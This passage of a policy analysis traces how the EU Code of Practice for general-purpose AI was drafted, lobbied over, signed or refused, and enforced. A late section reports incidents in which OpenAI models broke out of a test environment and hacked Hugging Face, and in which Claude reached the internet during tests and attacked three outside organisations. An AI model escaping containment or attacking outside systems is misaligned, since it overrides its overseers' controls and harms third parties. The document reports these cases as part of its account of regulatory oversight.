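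A hypothetical company has fully assessed a model, Alpha, and wants to release a successor, Beta, which scores clearly higher on general tests and is much better at finding software flaws. Beta fails the comparison with Alpha for cyber-attacks. It very probably fails for biological weapons too, even if it does no better on biology tests, because general scores count for every risk. The company must therefore look for outside evaluators for all four risks on the compulsory list. If it instead released a smaller version of Alpha with lower scores throughout and the same safeguards, it could rely on its own tests.

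For Beta, the company could publish a call for evaluators and keep it open for 20 business days. The Code gives this period as an example, and Soder and Oueslati had proposed a search of the same length. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in both the risk and model testing, can keep information secure, and agree to protect any trade secrets they see. These conditions respond to Google's concern about intellectual property. If the company finds a qualified group for cyber-attacks but none for loss of control, it may do the loss-of-control tests itself. It must then count the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that used no external evaluators would have to justify this to the AI Office.

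Microsoft proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment before release only if a model posed additional risks, qualified assessors were available and the provider lacked enough expertise of its own. Under that proposal, a company with a strong internal team could have released Beta without even a recommendation to involve outsiders. The largest developers can most easily hire such teams, so the proposal would have exempted many of the companies whose models most concern the regulators. The drafters did adopt a similar condition for cybersecurity, where a provider needs independent reviews of its protections only "if internal expertise is inadequate".

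The drafters refused to make external assessment optional, but they narrowed it. The third draft called for external assessments of systemic risk "including model evaluations". The final text requires only the evaluations, so outsiders must test what the model can do but need not review the company's conclusions about the risk.

After release, providers must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Microsoft had suggested bug bounties as one alternative to giving evaluators this access. The final text mentions them, but only as a way to monitor models and check security.

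### How the trade groups judged the final text

On 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the Code, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called it a "disproportionate burden" on providers. The association acknowledged that the safety measures were now clearer but still found them too prescriptive, citing external evaluations as its example. It repeated that key measures went beyond the Act and asked for more time. Supporters of outside testing saw the provision on external evaluations as progress, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed it as an answer to "longstanding concerns".

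BSA, which represents Microsoft among others, responded more warmly to the Code. Its policy director, Hadrien Valembois, praised the Code's "additional flexibility" and "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", according to an Agence Europe report reproduced by BSA (2025). BSA also welcomed better protection of trade secrets, though it too wanted companies to have more time to comply. Its response is consistent with the concessions Microsoft obtained on reporting and evaluators' qualifications, while CCIA Europe singled out the duty that the drafters had refused to make optional.

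## The US letter, the calls for a pause and Meta's refusal to sign

While the experts worked on the final text, opponents of the Code also lobbied outside the drafting process. The US government urged European governments not to adopt the latest draft. Companies and their associations asked politicians to postpone the AI Act itself, and Meta eventually refused to sign the Code.

### The letter from the US Mission

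In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter objecting to the Code. The letter is not public, and press reports do not name the governments. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the Mission opposed adopting the third draft, the latest at the time, as it stood.

Bloomberg's sources said the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the AI Act at large and offered to make its technology experts available to EU officials (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*). Agence Europe, in *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, cited Bloomberg for the stronger claim that the Mission wanted the Code withdrawn. Bloomberg's article does not go that far,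 and the Mission could have objected to the third draft and still accepted a revised one. No report identifies a measure that the Mission wanted changed, so outsiders cannot compare the letter with the final text as they can Microsoft's April paper.

The Commission confirmed receiving the letter and, as Agence Europe's headline indicates, did not intend to give up the Code. But a week after the first reports, it missed its 2 May deadline. An AI Office official quoted in Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* said the Commission had received requests to keep the consultations open longer. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributed the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. Both explanations could be true, since the official did not say who had made the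 requests.

The same official described US companies as "very proactive" and had not noticed any change in their attitude since Donald Trump took office. This suggests that the companies were still taking part in the drafting, but they could still have been applying pressure through other channels, such as complaints to the US government. In February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had told a Brussels event that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience".

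Kaplan's remark does not show that Meta prompted the letter. The administration had its own objections to EU technology rules, which Trump had called "a form of taxation" in January. In the week the letter became public, the EU fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million in separate cases, and a spokesman for the US National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion".

### The calls to stop the clock

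Other opponents asked to postpone the dates on which parts of the AI Act start to apply, under the slogan "stop the clock". Meta was already asking for this in Germany before the Code was final. Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025) shows that Meta's German subsidiary sent a two-page paper to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025. The subsidiary sent the same paper to members of the German parliament four days later and to the economy ministry on 13 June.

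Meta wanted a pause in implementing the Act, an extended enforcement process, and rules that fitted better with EU copyright law and the Digital Services Act. Its objections were therefore to the Act as well as the Code, so a better final draft of the Code could have addressed only some of them.

On 25 June, as EU leaders prepared to meet, CCIA Europe urged them to get a pause from the Commission because central requirements were not ready. Five days later, 33 European start-up founders and investors singled out the Code as "incomplete". They argued that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist "in workable form".

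The best-known appeal followed on 3 July. Caroli and Uuk counted 46 chief executives, who called themselves European "AI Champions". According to PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*, Politico also reported 46 signatories, while Kaplan spoke of more than 40 large businesses. The 33 founders and investors belong to the separate letter of 30 June. The signatories of the July letter included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral. Some reports say they asked for a two-year pause of the whole Act, but Caroli and Uuk say the request covered the duties for general-purpose models and those for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring.

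The complaint about unfinished rules had some basis, because the Code appeared only about three weeks before the duties took effect. Caroli and Uuk replied that the duties came from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, not from the Code, and that companies had known the starting date since 2024. They were right about the law, but a company that planned to rely on the Code still needed to know how the drafters would settle the questions Article 55 leaves open.

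The enforcement timetable gave Caroli and Uuk a stronger argument against a pause. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so companies already had a year to adapt. The strictest duties also applied to only a handful of developers, many of which had already published safety frameworks. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry best practice. Caroli and Uuk added that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared on time.

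Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had taken part in the drafting, and Caroli had helped to negotiate the Act, so neither was a neutral observer. However, anyone can check their points about the law and its timetable.

As the law firm King & Spalding reported in *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission ruled out any pause, and the duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025 as planned. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

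### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

A year later, companies got a delay, but not for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

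| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring or credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

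The chief executives had asked for a two-year pause on the Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for high-risk systems in regulated products by a year, but it did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The law firm Heuking (2026) concluded that the Omnibus left the provisions on these models unchanged. That is true of the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, but the Omnibus did end the Commission's power to approve codes.

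Late technical standards are another explanation for the high-risk delay, besides lobbying. Companies were supposed to use harmonised European standards to comply with the high-risk rules, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, the legislators gave the late standards as one reason for the postponement, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. By then, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It pointed providers to the Code instead, so the argument that companies lacked a practical way to comply was much weaker for these models once the Code existed.

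The Omnibus even extended supervision for some developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the law clarifies the Office's role where one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, such as law enforcement and financial institutions.

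Critics who wanted lighter rules were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Meta also sent the German digital ministry two more lobbying papers in February and March 2026, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation. The 31 August entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, a month after the Omnibus took effect, still listed the request for a pause (Bundestag Lobbyregister, 2026).

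### Why Meta refused and the others signed

As early as 4 February 2025, when the Code was in its second draft, Kaplan called it "unworkable and infeasible" and said that Meta would not sign it as it stood. He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", as Stieffatre (2025) reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*. This second complaint was at least specific, because Meta had made its Llama models available for others to download and adapt.

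Meta gave its final refusal on 18 July, eight days after the Commission published the Code. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quoted Kaplan as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also feared that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

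Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. In the passages Kroet quoted, he did not mention the risk list or external evaluations, or identify a legal uncertainty that a company could ask the AI Office to resolve. His claim about exceeding the Act could refer to external evaluations, but nothing he said confirms that they were Meta's reason for refusing.

He also cited the chief executives' letter of 3 July to support his position. Mistral's head had signed that letter, but Mistral signed the Code as well, so a company could evidently want more time to comply with the Act and still accept the Code.

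Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed in full. According to Euronews, Google had announced its signature a few days earlier while repeating its concerns about the effect of EU rules on innovation. In February, a Google executive had told Politico that requirements for third-party testing went too far, but the text Google signed still required external evaluations.

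Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains the duties that the trade associations had attacked as excessive. xAI has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta could have signed only the other two chapters, but it rejected all three, so its refusal was about more than the risk assessment rules.

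The European Commission's list of signatories has since shrunk. An earlier version, in the Commission's overview of the Code, had 28 names plus xAI. By September 2026 the list had 21 plus xAI. Eight lesser-known organisations, such as Accexible and Lawise, were no longer on it, and AI Studio Delta had joined. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all remained, and Meta was still absent.

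### What the threat was worth

The threat not to sign gave companies leverage because the Commission needed their signatures more than any single measure. The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet in May stressed that it was important for companies to sign, and the Commission planned to assess their intentions before deciding on the Code. The safety chapter applies to so few developers that it would have had little practical use as a common standard if three or four of them had not signed. The AI Office would then have had to examine each company's own methods.

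This leverage depended on timing. In February, Kaplan objected to the Code as it then stood, which left room for concessions. By July the text was final, and Meta could no longer obtain changes in return for signing. The threat was also stronger while several large developers might carry it out together. Once the others had signed, the Commission had its common standard and Meta was an exception. Caroli and Uuk argued that a company that refused to sign would ultimately harm itself by losing regulators' trust.

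Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. It can still sign later, because the European Commission has set no deadline. Until it does, it cannot take part as a signatory in the taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently.

Meta nevertheless kept seeking changes to the Code. On 5 September 2025 it sent the German economy ministry a three-page paper, listed in the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025). In it, Meta asked for the Code, the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models and the transparency templates to be revised and harmonised.

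### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), Xinhua's report on the Commission's announcement, lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that advanced developers must address, alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. This suggests that the Commission expects providers to address more than the four compulsory risks, though a news agency's summary does not show how strictly it will enforce the rest.

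The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Meta was among them, but his account indicates that the Office was assessing both signatories and non-signatories against the Code.

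The AI Office's first publicly known inquiry into particular companies concerns two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which had called loss of control "speculative" in its comments on the first draft. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office was examining both cases (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

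The Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the Office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Companies had tried to make external evaluation optional during the drafting, and it was among the first subjects the Office asked about.

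Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It is unclear whether it can act, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. However, Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far.

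No comparable action against Meta under the AI Act had become public by early December 2026. However, the Commission confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told it of plans to release its AI agent Muse in the EU, as Κωστάκη (2026) reported in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*. If the model behind Muse poses systemic risk under the Act, Meta will have to show the AI Office, without relying on the Code, how it has assessed and reduced that risk.
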